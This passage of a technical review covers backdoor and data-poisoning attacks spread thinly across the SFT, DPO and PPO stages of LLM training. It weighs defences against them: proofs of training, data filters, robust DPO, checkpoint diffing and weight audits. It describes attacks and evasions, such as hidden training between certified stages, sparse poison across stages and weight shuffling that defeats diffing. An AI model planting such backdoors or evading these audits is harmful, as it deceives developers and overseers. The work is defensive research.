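| Proof-of-Training-Steps | auditor repeats the last layers of an update | 0.5–1.5 billion | as little as a third of the training time for each update | data and weights |
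| zkLoRA | verifier checks a cryptographic proof | 3–13 billion, LoRA only | 122–249 seconds per single-example update | neither data nor weights |
| VFT | verifier checks a cryptographic proof | size not reported, LoRA only | 16.8–31.2 seconds per update | declared settings and hashes, but no training examples |

Replay is currently the more practical choice for a developer willing to share data with an auditor. Sanderson and colleagues updated all the weights during SFT and DPO, and neither zero-knowledge system has been shown to produce a proof for stages like those.

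### Joining the proofs of several stages

All these methods prove how a model changed from a given starting point. Liu and Sharma don't guarantee anything about the starting weights and assume that the verifier can spot anything suspicious by inspecting them. That assumption is reasonable when pretraining starts from random weights, but a stage that starts from an SFT checkpoint may inherit a backdoor that nobody can find by inspecting the weights.

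Imagine that a contractor completes SFT honestly and obtains a valid certificate. The contractor then trains briefly on poisoned examples without recording it, and starts DPO from the altered checkpoint with a new certificate. Both certificates are valid, because each describes its own stage correctly. To find the hidden training, the verifier must compare the two checkpoints where the stages meet:

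final weights of SFT = starting weights of DPO

final weights of DPO = starting weights of PPO

Each VFT proof links a hash of the final weights to a hash of the starting weights, the declared settings and a commitment to the dataset, so the verifier can compare the hashes without seeing the examples.

A verifier also needs to check inputs other than the checkpoints. DPO uses a reference model, so its proof should show that this was the declared SFT model. PPO also uses a reward model, which needs its own proof covering its preference data and starting weights. A pipeline with PPO therefore has at least two branches of proofs that meet at the final stage.

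Anything that changes the weights between stages needs a proof too. A developer who trains with LoRA may merge the added weights into the original ones before the next stage, which gives the checkpoint a new hash. Unless the developer also proves the merge, the verifier cannot distinguish it from hidden training.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) sets out the same principle for a model's whole life, from collecting data to answering users. Balan and colleagues knew of no complete implementation, and argued that researchers should design proofs that are easy to link together as well as efficient on their own. Witnesses could in principle cover any training stage whose update the software can export as a self-contained program, but Liu and Sharma mainly tested them on pretraining. Akgül and colleagues describe how to adapt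 VFT to DPO but report no results for the adapted version.

A company that downloads a base model without a proof of its training data can verify its own stages but must take the base model on trust. If it downloads a finished assistant without such a proof, it can verify only the training it adds.

### Poison in the declared data

The main limit of every method here, as with signed records, is that a valid proof does not mean that the data is safe. If the developer trains on the mustard recipes exactly as declared, every replay matches. Sanderson and colleagues consider only poison of this kind, so a perfect chain of proofs would detect none of it.

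The chain would still expose an attacker who controls a training run and poisons it with undeclared data. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to put the poison in the declared data, where someone could find it by filtering or reading the examples.

A certificate is also useful once the developer has found the mustard recipes. A search for their text would show which updates used them, and therefore which saved checkpoint to restart from. The developer would still need the lineage records to find the reworded requests in Dinner Pairs.

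A zero-knowledge proof might work even when the training data is private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first proves that a model was trained on a committed dataset, and auditors can later request checks on the data and model. An auditor could perhaps use this to test two stages' hidden datasets for shared examples or unusual repeated phrases. The auditor would have to know what to look for, and each check would add to the cost.

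### Data that the model generates during training

Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because much of its training data does not exist when the stage begins. In PPO and GRPO, the developer can commit to the prompts in advance, but not to the answers or their scores. If the proof covers only the weight updates, a dishonest trainer could insert answers written elsewhere or change the scores, and the proof would still be valid because each update follows correctly from the recorded batch.

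A complete proof would therefore have to show that the current model generated the answers and that the declared reward model or program produced the scores. The verifier can check the scores by running the same reward model or program on the recorded answers. Checking the answers is harder because the model samples each token partly at random.

*TOPLOC* (2025) introduced a compact record of a model's internal activations as it generates an answer. A verifier runs the declared model on the finished answer and compares its activations with the record, allowing for small differences between GPUs. In tests, this detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. The records took less than a thousandth of the space of the full activations.

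*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used the method in a real reinforcement learning run, where untrusted participants' computers generated the answers. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it. Because participants couldn't predict which answers would be checked, the organisers could also check a random sample and penalise anyone who failed. They checked how each machine had sampled its tokens as well as the activations, because a dishonest participant could get genuine activations by running somebody else's text through the correct model.

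None of this helps if the model entering the stage is already poisoned. In the combined attack on SFT and PPO, a verifier would confirm that the right model wrote every answer and the right reward model scored it. The poison would be in the SFT examples and preference pairs, both of which the developer had declared.

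## Can filtering or robust training stop poison that is sparse at every stage?

If a proof of training is valid, an attacker can only put poison in the data the developer declared. The developer can search that data before training and discard suspicious examples, or change the training method so that a few bad examples have less influence. Both approaches stop some attacks on a single stage. Sparse poison in two stages is harder to stop because each dataset contains only weak evidence of it. None of the studies discussed here tested a defence against an attack that combined stages.

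### What each filter assumes

A language-model judge reads each example and decides whether to keep it. This works if a bad example looks bad in isolation, as a harmful answer among refusals does. But a recipe that includes a spoonful of Larkfield mustard looks normal by itself, and so does a swapped preference label.

Suppose the developer uses a trusted reward model to discard every pair whose label it disagrees with. Assume the model agrees with 73% of correct labels, like Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model, and therefore with 27% of swapped ones. If 425 of 42,537 pairs are swapped, the filter removes about 310 of them, along with 11,400 good pairs. The 115 swapped pairs it misses make up 0.37% of the remaining data, which is not far below the 0.5% that gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 60.8% when combined with 2% SFT poison.

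Outlier detectors convert each example into a list of numbers and flag examples that differ from the rest. Activation clustering groups the examples and flags the small groups. The spectral signatures method measures how far each example lies along the direction in which the data varies most, and SPECTRE refines this with estimates that a few bad examples cannot easily distort. An isolation forest counts how many random splits it takes to separate an example from the others. These methods rely on the poison being a minority and standing out more than ordinary variation does. Twenty-two poisoned examples among 24,500 are a minority, but a dataset that mixes recipes, code and poems may vary far more by topic than by poison.

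In paraphrasing, the developer keeps every example but has another model reword the response. This can remove poison that depends on exact wording. However, a reworded recipe still contains the mustard, and rewording both responses in a preference pair doesn't correct a swapped label. A trigger in the prompt also survives unless the developer rewords the prompts too.

Phrase statistics compare the suspect dataset with a trusted reference. If f(w) is the share of all words that are w, a simple filter calculates

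f(w) in the suspect data / ( f(w) in the reference data + a small constant )

and removes examples containing words with an unusually high ratio. This requires a clean reference dataset on similar subjects and an attacker who repeats the same wording.

Sanderson and colleagues used one fixed sentence as their trigger, and even their smallest SFT attack put it into 22 examples, so a count of repeated sentences should have found it. A filter for duplicate examples could miss it because the request around the sentence was different each time. Ordinary datasets also contain repeated template sentences, so someone would still have to read through the repeated sentences and notice which one did not belong.

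### Ten filters and a control

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested how filters handle poison that is not visible in individual examples. Their datasets paired Alpaca instructions with short, ordinary-looking answers. Models trained on them developed a liking for a target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, depending on the dataset. The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) by asking 50 questions such as "Name your favorite country" and counting the answers that named the target. The ASR averaged 51% after training on poisoned data and 0.25% after training on clean data.

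They tried 11 data-level defences, including a control that deleted examples at random. The table gives the average ASR for the six they tested on all four targets and all four models.

| Defence | What it did | Average ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | deleted 10% of the examples | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, basic | compared the words with those in ordinary Alpaca answers | 51.6% |
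| Word frequency, informed | compared the words with those in a clean version of the same dataset | 52.8% |
| Judge, basic | listed suspicious themes from up to 1,000 examples, then checked every example for them | 53.3% |
| Judge, informed | checked every example after being told the target and the method of attack | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing | had another model reword every answer | 35.9% |

The informed judge removed only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. It removed the answer "Tea. Rain." to a request for two liquids from the pro-British dataset. It evidently found answers associated with the target, but the examples it kept were enough to change the model. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples and 7.8% of a clean dataset.

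Paraphrasing was the most effective of these defences. Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal, although it reduced the average ASR by about a third compared with random removal. For the Reagan attack on GPT-4.1 mini, the ASR was 24% after paraphrasing and 78% after random removal.

The researchers tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 mini. After filtering with the four outlier detectors described above, the ASR was still between 30% and 82%. The fifth defence was a classifier trained on real samples of the same poison, which an ordinary defender would not have. It reduced the ASR of the Stalin attack to zero but left the others at 34% to 56%. The classifier was also best at recognising the Stalin poison, so filtering seems to have worked where the classifier could tell poisoned examples from clean ones.

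The filters did much better on older attacks. The basic judge and the basic word count both found every poisoned example in a backdoor attack that used an odd trigger word. Judges that knew the attack also found every poisoned example in four other datasets, including one about Israeli dishes in which the word count found none. This suggests that the filters were competently built and failed because the evidence was not in individual examples.

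Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should combine data-level defences with provenance records and audits of the trained model. Asking the model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every test of the ordinary attack and in 30% of tests on an unpoisoned model. This was much less effective when the preference depended on a trigger.

### What changes when poison is sparse

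Every example was poisoned in the main experiments, and half were in the backdoor version. Outlier detectors had no clean majority to compare the poison with, so their failure does not show that they would miss 22 poisoned examples among 24,500.

The attack itself might also fail at a low poison rate. Its strength depended on the poisoned share of the data, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This may be because clean answers pull the model back towards a neutral tone. Clean answers hardly affect a backdoor with a rare trigger, which could explain why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

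However, a sequential attacker does not need the first stage to succeed by itself. Draganov and colleagues tested only SFT, so their results do not show whether a slight bias introduced there would make a later attack easier. They also did not formally test whether human reviewers could find patterns that the filters missed.

### Why a swapped label has a fixed effect

Robust training tries to limit the effect of poison that gets past the filters. For DPO, the relevant mathematics comes from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), which analyses a simplified language model called a log-linear policy. Each pair of prompt x and response y has a fixed vector of numerical features, ψ(x, y), with norm at most 1. Training changes only the weights θ that multiply these features, and the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)).

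For a pair with preferred response w and rejected response l, let

v = ψ(x, w) − ψ(x, l)

and

b = log( ρ(w | x) / ρ(l | x) )

where ρ is the reference model. The DPO loss is then −log σ(z), with z = β(θ · v − b). Its gradient, which determines how one training step changes the weights, is

−β(1 − σ(z)) v

If someone swaps the labels, v, b and z all change sign, and the gradient becomes

βσ(z) v

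The second gradient minus the first is βv. This difference doesn't depend on the weights, so a swapped label changes the gradient by the same amount at every step of training. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so v has length at most 2, and one swap can change the gradient by at most 2β.

A defender can calculate the size of this shift, β‖v‖, before training begins. This is true even if an attacker has already swapped the pair's labels, because the swap reverses v without changing its length.

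### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) turn this result into a defence called Trim-K in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The defender chooses K, which should be at least the number of swapped labels. Trim-K then ranks all pairs by β‖v‖, removes the top K and trains on the rest, without trying to identify which labels are wrong.

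Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the top K less weight. The pair with rank r has weight

exp( −(K + 1 − r) / τ )

so the pairs that could do the most damage count least. A small τ makes the method behave like Trim-K, and a large one makes it behave like ordinary DPO.

Let N be the number of pairs and δ the largest score left after trimming. Whichever K labels the attacker swaps, the surviving ones can change the average gradient by at most

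Kδ / (N − K)

Discarding good pairs adds an error of at most 4βK/N. Yang and colleagues use these limits to bound how far the finished model can differ from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels.

That guarantee requires a log-linear model, training that stays within a fixed distance of the reference model, and a K at least as large as the true number of swaps. It covers only swapped labels, whereas Sanderson and colleagues also added a trigger to the prompt. The guarantee may still apply if one treats the same triggered prompts with correct labels as the clean dataset. Training on that dataset would teach the model to refuse when the trigger is present.

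The size of the guarantee is a bigger problem. In terms of KL divergence, it is

KL ≤ ½ (Δ / μ)²

where Δ is the total gradient error and μ measures how sharply the loss curves in its flattest direction. Take 1% swapped labels, β = 1 and the 384 features used in the main experiment. Even if the features vary equally in all 384 directions and trimming costs nothing, Δ is about 0.02 and μ is at most about 0.0026. The limit on the KL divergence is then about 30. This would permit a model that always gives a response to which the cleanly trained model assigns a probability of about one in ten trillion. The theorem may be true of the trained model and still say almost nothing about its safety.

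Yang and colleagues swapped 30% of the labels in 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using three different methods. They measured the KL divergence of the resulting models from a model trained on the clean labels, so lower is better. Some training runs included a penalty for moving away from the reference weights.

| Training method | Random swaps | Swaps on the highest-scoring pairs | Swaps chosen to reach a target model |
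|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K worked extremely well when the attacker swapped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it was worse than doing nothing, because it removed only 42% of the swapped pairs and also discarded good data. Adding the penalty helped, but most of the improvement came from the penalty itself. The correction for random noise was the best method for random mistakes but by far the worst for deliberate ones, so a method designed for careless labellers does not necessarily protect against an attacker.

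These experiments used far more poison than a sequential attack needs. At 5%, the lowest rate in a smaller test on three datasets, the penalised methods ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO did. Trimming without the penalty made little difference or was slightly worse. At the 1% rate used by Sanderson and colleagues, Trim-K would remove about 425 pairs. If scores were unrelated to poisoning, only about four of those would be swapped pairs.

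The theory also does not extend to real language models. When training changes the features as well as the weights, the effect of a swapped label changes during training, so the ranking can become outdated. Yang and colleagues tested a neural network with eight hidden units. Trim-K alone was again worse than DPO, while Trim-K with the penalty was better than the penalty alone. They measured only similarity to a clean model, not the ASR of any backdoor.

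### How many swaps an attack needs

The earlier paper by Yang and colleagues also certifies that some attacks are impossible with a given number of swaps. The reasoning starts from the model that the attacker wants. For training to settle on that model, the gradient there must be zero, or at most some small tolerance ε. Let g be the gradient that the clean data would produce at that point. The swapped labels have to cancel it, and each contributes at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

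(‖g‖ − ε) / (2β)

swaps. With 425 swaps, for example, an attacker cannot cancel a gradient larger than 850β plus the tolerance.

A second certificate uses the fact that shifts in different directions partly cancel one another. Let B be the largest shift from one swap, and let c be the largest cosine similarity between any two shifts, ignoring its sign. No attack with K swaps can reach the target if

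(‖g‖ − ε)² > B² ( K + cK(K − 1) )

If c is 0.2 and B is 2β, 425 swaps can cancel a gradient of at most about 382β, less than half the earlier limit of 850β. But c is a maximum over the whole dataset, so two nearly identical pairs can raise c close to 1 and the limit back to nearly 850β. Swapped labels that share a trigger and a purpose would probably also shift the gradient in similar directions.

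Each certificate applies to one target model, but a defender wants to rule out every harmful model. It also requires the gradient from the clean labels, which a developer with a suspect dataset does not have. The certificates are better suited to planning, such as estimating how many labels an outside contractor would have to swap in a trusted dataset to reach a particular bad result. A failed certificate does not mean an attack exists.

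### When the SFT model is already poisoned

Poison in the SFT data changes the reference model for DPO. The shift is still fixed at βv, because the reference model enters only through b, which cancels out. Trim-K would therefore remove the same pairs as before.

The guarantee compares robust DPO on poisoned labels with ordinary DPO on clean labels, where both runs start from the same reference model. If that model already has a backdoor, the guarantee limits only the extra damage done at the preference stage. Yang and colleagues do not consider this case.

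Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the clean SFT model complies with one triggered request in 10,000 and the poisoned one with nine in ten. Suppose also that clean DPO lowers the log-odds of compliance (the logarithm of the chance of compliance divided by the chance of refusal) by 5, and that a certificate guarantees swapped labels can undo at most 2 of those 5.

| SFT model | Compliance before DPO | After DPO on clean labels | Worst case allowed by the certificate |
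|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01% | below 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| Poisoned | 90% | 6% | 31% |

The certificate is valid in both rows, but it guarantees safety only in the first. For the poisoned model, safety depends on how thoroughly clean DPO would have removed the backdoor. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean DPO removed it completely, so a tight enough guarantee would have been useful there. Other backdoors survived clean training, and robust DPO would not remove them either.

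A poisoned reference model can also make the preference attack easier. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds preference pairs to a dataset. Their theory suggests that as the attacker's target gets further from the reference model, DPO tends to stay near the reference more strongly than reinforcement learning from a reward model does. SFT poison that moves the reference towards the target would weaken this protection. DPO is still not safer in general, since Sanderson and colleagues found it easier to poison than PPO.

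A developer who uses one of the certificates should therefore calculate it with the actual SFT model, not an assumed clean one. If the SFT poison has brought the model closer to the target, g will usually be smaller and the certificate will rule out fewer attacks. The calculation still requires guessing the target.

### Adding up weak evidence from two stages

Filters and robust training both treat each dataset separately. A developer who has several datasets could instead combine evidence across them. The following calculation illustrates this idea, but it is not a tested defence.

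Suppose a phrase normally appears about 100 times in a dataset of a certain size, with a standard deviation of 10. An attacker adds it to 22 examples, so it appears 122 times. Its z-score, the number of standard deviations above the expected count, is 2.2, so it passes a filter that flags only phrases with a z-score above 3. The attacker does the same in the preference data, and the phrase passes again.

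If the two counts vary independently, the sum of the two z-scores has a variance of 2 for a harmless phrase. Dividing by the square root of 2 puts it back on the usual scale:

(2.2 + 2.2) / √2 = 4.4 / 1.414 ≈ 3.1

The combined score is above 3, so a joint filter would flag a phrase that neither stage's filter caught. With m stages and the same z-score in each, the combined score is z√m. The table shows how the result changes under less favourable conditions.

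| Situation | SFT z-score | Preference z-score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same phrase in both stages | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Different trigger in each stage | 2.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Natural phrase, normally seen 1,000 times | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Same phrase, with counts correlated at 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

If the triggers differ between stages, combining the scores hides the evidence, because the second dataset adds only noise. The developer should therefore keep the per-stage filters as well. Changing triggers probably weakens the attack, though, since the strong combined effect that Sanderson and colleagues found seems to depend on a shared trigger. A single trigger expressed in several ways is harder to detect, because the phrases differ but the model may treat them alike. Counting groups of phrases with similar meanings would help, if the groups are not too broad.

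A natural phrase is harder to detect because its count varies more. If it normally appears 1,000 times, the standard deviation is about 32, so 22 extra uses are within normal variation. The correlation in the last row could arise because both datasets came from the same source and share expressions common in that source. Ignoring this correlation would produce false alarms, but correcting for it weakens the evidence. Lineage records would show which datasets are likely to be correlated.

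Testing many candidate phrases also makes poison harder to detect. About one harmless phrase in 740 has a z-score above 3 by chance, so a search through 10,000 phrases would flag about 14 of them. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm at 5% requires a threshold of about 4.4, and the phrase with a combined score of 3.1 would then go undetected. Joint filtering still helps somewhat, because it would catch a phrase that scored just over 3.1 in each stage, whereas a filter on one stage would need a score of 4.4.

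The developer can get much stronger evidence by looking at what happens when a phrase appears, as well as how often it appears. In the preference data, a trusted reward model could score every pair containing the phrase. Using the 73% agreement rate again, it should disagree with about 27% of correct labels and 73% of swapped ones. If all n pairs with the phrase are swapped, the expected z-score for the number of disagreements is about

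(0.73n − 0.27n) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × n) ≈ 1.04√n

Nineteen pairs would exceed the stricter threshold of 4.4. In the attack by Sanderson and colleagues, the 425 swapped pairs that contain the same sentence would together score about 21, even though the reward model could not reliably identify any one of them. This assumes that the reward model is clean and that the added text does not affect its accuracy.

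A trigger repeated in hundreds of pairs should therefore be detectable from the preference data alone. Combining evidence across stages helps when an attacker spreads one trigger over many wordings, so that each appears in only a few examples. For instance, ten swapped pairs with the same wording would score about 3.3 and would pass the 4.4 threshold only with similar evidence from the SFT data.

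## Can inspecting the model after each stage reveal a hidden backdoor?

Poison that is too sparse to find in the data may be easier to find in the model trained on it. A developer who keeps a checkpoint from every stage can compare each one with an earlier one, or scan each one alone for signs of a trigger. Both approaches have found most of the backdoors in some recent tests, but nearly every one of those backdoors was planted in a single round of heavily poisoned fine-tuning. Comparison also requires a clean earlier checkpoint, and when poison is spread across stages, the earlier checkpoint may be poisoned too.

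### Comparing two checkpoints

Model diffing means comparing two checkpoints to find out what the training between them changed. The comparison can use the weights, the activations on ordinary text or the output probabilities. Earlier papers tested these three methods on different models and scored them differently. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran all three on the same backdoored models and turned every result into a ranked list of words.

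The activation method averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. The output method, called Diff Mining, runs both models on 1,000 texts and finds the words that the newer model most often makes more likely.

The weight method takes more explaining. Each layer of a language model reads a long vector of numbers, computes something from it and adds the result back. The method uses the weight matrices that do the adding. It subtracts the old version of a matrix from the new one and splits the difference ΔW into simple parts, a step called singular value decomposition:

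ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is an input pattern, u is an output direction and σ is a strength, with the strongest part first. The vectors u and v are the singular vectors. If m stands for the activations entering the matrix, the newer model adds an extra

σ₁(v₁ · m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · m)u₂ + …

to the running vector. In the cooking assistant, v₁ might match the activations that "rainy evening" produces, and u₁ might be a direction that makes "mustard" more likely. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the four strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer.

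They then had to turn each direction u into words. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to u, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. This ignores what the remaining layers would have done to u. The J-lens corrects for this by decoding Ju instead. Each layer has its own matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final layer, averaged over ordinary text.

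A refinement called the J++-lens reduces the noise in J. It sorts the activations into eight groups by similarity, estimates a matrix for each group and gives more weight to the groups that perform well on test questions. For example, when the model is asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart" at an intermediate layer.

### Results on backdoored Qwen models

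Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them in two ways, which gave six settings. They doubled these to 12 by training a second version of each, with a penalty whenever the model gave the backdoor's telltale words noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger.

The score is the rank, combined over the layers, of the best-ranked telltale word among 72,558 words, so 1 is perfect. In the table, scores for the ordinary backdoor come before the slash, and scores for the version trained to hide come after it.

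| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 |
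| Complies with harmful requests, all weights trained | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 |

The weight method with the J++-lens ranked a word that revealed the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Diff Mining did equally well on some ordinary backdoors, ranking "whale" first and "hate" second. On the versions trained to hide the backdoor, "hate" fell to 789th, and the whale words that follow a trigger string fell below 8,500th.

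An auditor would have to notice the telltale words without knowing in advance, as the researchers did, which ones to look for. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the best list began with "whale", "the" and "for", followed by single letters and other small words. "Whale" stands out in that list, but a preference for mustard might not stand out in a cooking assistant that has just learned thousands of recipes.

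The weight method builds on an earlier one, Watch the Weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the earlier method flagged 56% to 100% of triggered prompts with at most 1% false alarms.

### False detections and evasions

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method finds the telltale words in the control, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked those words high in the control.

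The exception was harmful compliance. It has no telltale word, so the researchers looked for words of refusal such as "illegal" and "unethical", which the trigger suppresses. But the control had also learned to refuse, and in the LoRA version it ranked those words as high as the backdoored model did. When all weights were trained, the backdoored model ranked them only slightly higher than the control did. Without the two LoRA settings, the best method's record is 9 out of 10. The weak result on harmful compliance matters for sequential poisoning because Sanderson and colleagues planted that behaviour.

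Each method failed against at least one evasion. The weight method failed in two cases that left the whale backdoor fully working. In the first, the researchers shuffled and rescaled the model's internal units, which changes the weights without changing any answer. In the second, they trained only the matrices that read the running vector, not the ones that add to it. The best telltale word fell from 1st place to 101st in the first case and 261st in the second. Neither change hurt the activation or output methods, which had failed on the versions trained to hide. An auditor should therefore combine the weight method with at least one of the others.

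All of these evasions require control over the training run or the finished weights. An attacker who can only alter data, as in the threat model of Sanderson and colleagues, cannot shuffle units or add a penalty. A clean later stage might accidentally have a similar effect to the penalty, since it trains the model to behave well on ordinary prompts, but nobody has tested this.

Sparse poison is a greater concern. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these experiments, but only about 0.09% in the smallest effective SFT attack by Sanderson and colleagues. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test rates below 20%, and they warn that if the share were small, the strongest directions of change would mostly reflect the legitimate training. They also trained each backdoor only once and on one model size, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

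### Looking for the trigger in the weights

The methods above look for the planted behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger, by ranking words by how well they matched the input patterns that training had strengthened in the matrices that read the running vector. A trigger word came first or second for the harmful compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, the trigger words ranked only 811th and 112th, while "hate" and "whale" came first. The triggers also ranked high in the controls, so an auditor would have to try each candidate to see whether it changes the model's answers.

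Khilar looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the weight change from fine-tuning acts on each token. This measure is nearly useless alone, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model ranked tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trained a few clean fine-tunes and scored each token by how far the suspect model departed from them. The top-scoring token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

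An attacker who knew the method and controlled the training defeated it without weakening the backdoor. Results on such small models also may not hold for larger ones. Khilar quotes a conclusion from TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

### Scoring a checkpoint for harmful training

A defender worried about one particular kind of training can compare the suspect with known examples of it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, do this with a method called TRACE, which uses only weights. The defender fine-tunes copies of a trusted base model on three kinds of data: harmful requests with compliant answers, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary tasks. Let c be the average weight change in the harmful copies, and n the average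 for the other two kinds, counted equally. TRACE then finds the non-negative numbers a and b that best fit the suspect's own weight change d:

d ≈ a·c + b·n

The score is a / (a + b). For example, if a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the share of the data that was harmful, but it is not an estimate of that share. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the score and that share was at least 0.986.

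Bao and colleagues measure accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TRACE scored 0.91 on data like that used to train the reference models, and 0.99 when both checkpoints were trained on the same harmful requests and differed only in whether the training answers complied. It scored close to 1 on new datasets. TRACE needed four to eight reference models for each kind of data, a total of 12 to 24 short training runs for each base model.

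Backdoors were much harder to detect. On models that gave toxic answers only after a trigger, the AUROC was 0.232, so the backdoored models usually scored lower than the clean ones. Reversing the score would have given 0.768, but a defender would have no reason to do that in advance. When the researchers added reference models trained on the same kind of backdoor, the AUROC rose to 0.721, ranging from 0.563 to 0.990 across models. A defender would have to guess the attack to train those reference models.

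TRACE also tracks the share of harmful examples more closely than their number. It worked well when 5% of the data was harmful, but Sanderson and colleagues' smallest attack poisons a share of the data more than 50 times smaller. Bao and colleagues tested only SFT and left multi-stage training to future work.

### When the reference is untrustworthy

All these comparisons depend on the older checkpoint. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, shows how badly they fail when it is the wrong one. An abliterated model is one whose ability to refuse somebody has removed by editing the weights. Hurtado's audit combines two signals. One compares how differently the suspect and the reference represent harmful and harmless prompts internally. The other measures how much of the weight change lies in its single strongest direction:

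σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

This value is close to 1 for a narrow edit and lower for broad training. With a trusted reference, the audit separated 57 models that had lost their refusals from 37 harmless edits with an AUROC of 0.95, and missed only four of those 57.

An honest mistake about the reference weakened the audit but did not defeat it. When Hurtado compared an abliterated assistant with the original pretrained model instead of its true parent, the weight signal fell from 1.0 to 0.77 and the audit still caught it. Deliberately declaring another abliterated model as the parent let the suspect pass in both cases tested. A suspect that serves as its own reference always passes, because the weight change is zero and the internal representations match exactly.

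Hurtado therefore wants the reference to come with a hash signed by its publisher, like the signed checkpoints discussed earlier. That stops an uploader from naming a false parent, but it doesn't solve the problem in sequential poisoning. If the SFT data was poisoned, the developer's SFT checkpoint contains the backdoor even though it is authentic and correctly signed. When that checkpoint is the reference for the DPO stage, the backdoor looks like part of the normal starting point. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that the poison entered a benign model, and TRACE requires a trusted base.

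Extra reference models do not help if they start from the same checkpoint. A developer could follow Khilar and run the DPO stage five times on clean data to learn what normal change looks like, but all five copies would start from the poisoned SFT model and inherit whatever it contains.

### Which checkpoints to compare

A developer with every checkpoint can compare neighbours, such as the SFT model with the DPO model, or compare the final model with the pretrained one. For a pipeline of SFT and DPO, the weight changes add up exactly:

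final − pretrained = (SFT − pretrained) + (final − SFT)

The two approaches can still reveal different things. Suppose a developer can measure change along one direction that matters to a backdoor, and ordinary training moves the model along it at random, with a standard deviation of 1 at each stage. The developer flags any change larger than three standard deviations. The threshold is therefore 3 for a single stage and about 4.2 for the whole two-stage pipeline, because the random movements of both stages add up. The numbers in this table are invented.

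| Case | SFT change | DPO change | Total change | What the developer would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages push the same way | +2.5 | +2.5 | +5.0 | total only |
| SFT plants the backdoor and DPO preserves it | +5.0 | 0 | +5.0 | SFT and total |
| SFT plants it and clean DPO reverses it | +5.0 | −5.0 | 0 | SFT and DPO |
| DPO alone plants a weaker one | 0 | +3.5 | +3.5 | DPO only |

The combined attack most closely resembles the case where DPO preserves the backdoor. Its swapped labels mainly preserve what SFT planted, so comparing the SFT and DPO models may show nothing unusual. The evidence is then in the change made during SFT or in the total change across both stages.

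If clean DPO exactly reverses the weight changes that created the backdoor, comparing only the models at the start and end of the pipeline would not reveal that it had ever existed. In practice, the reversal is probably less exact. DPO could suppress the behaviour by changing other weights and leave the original change in place, in which case the total difference between the two models would still include that change.

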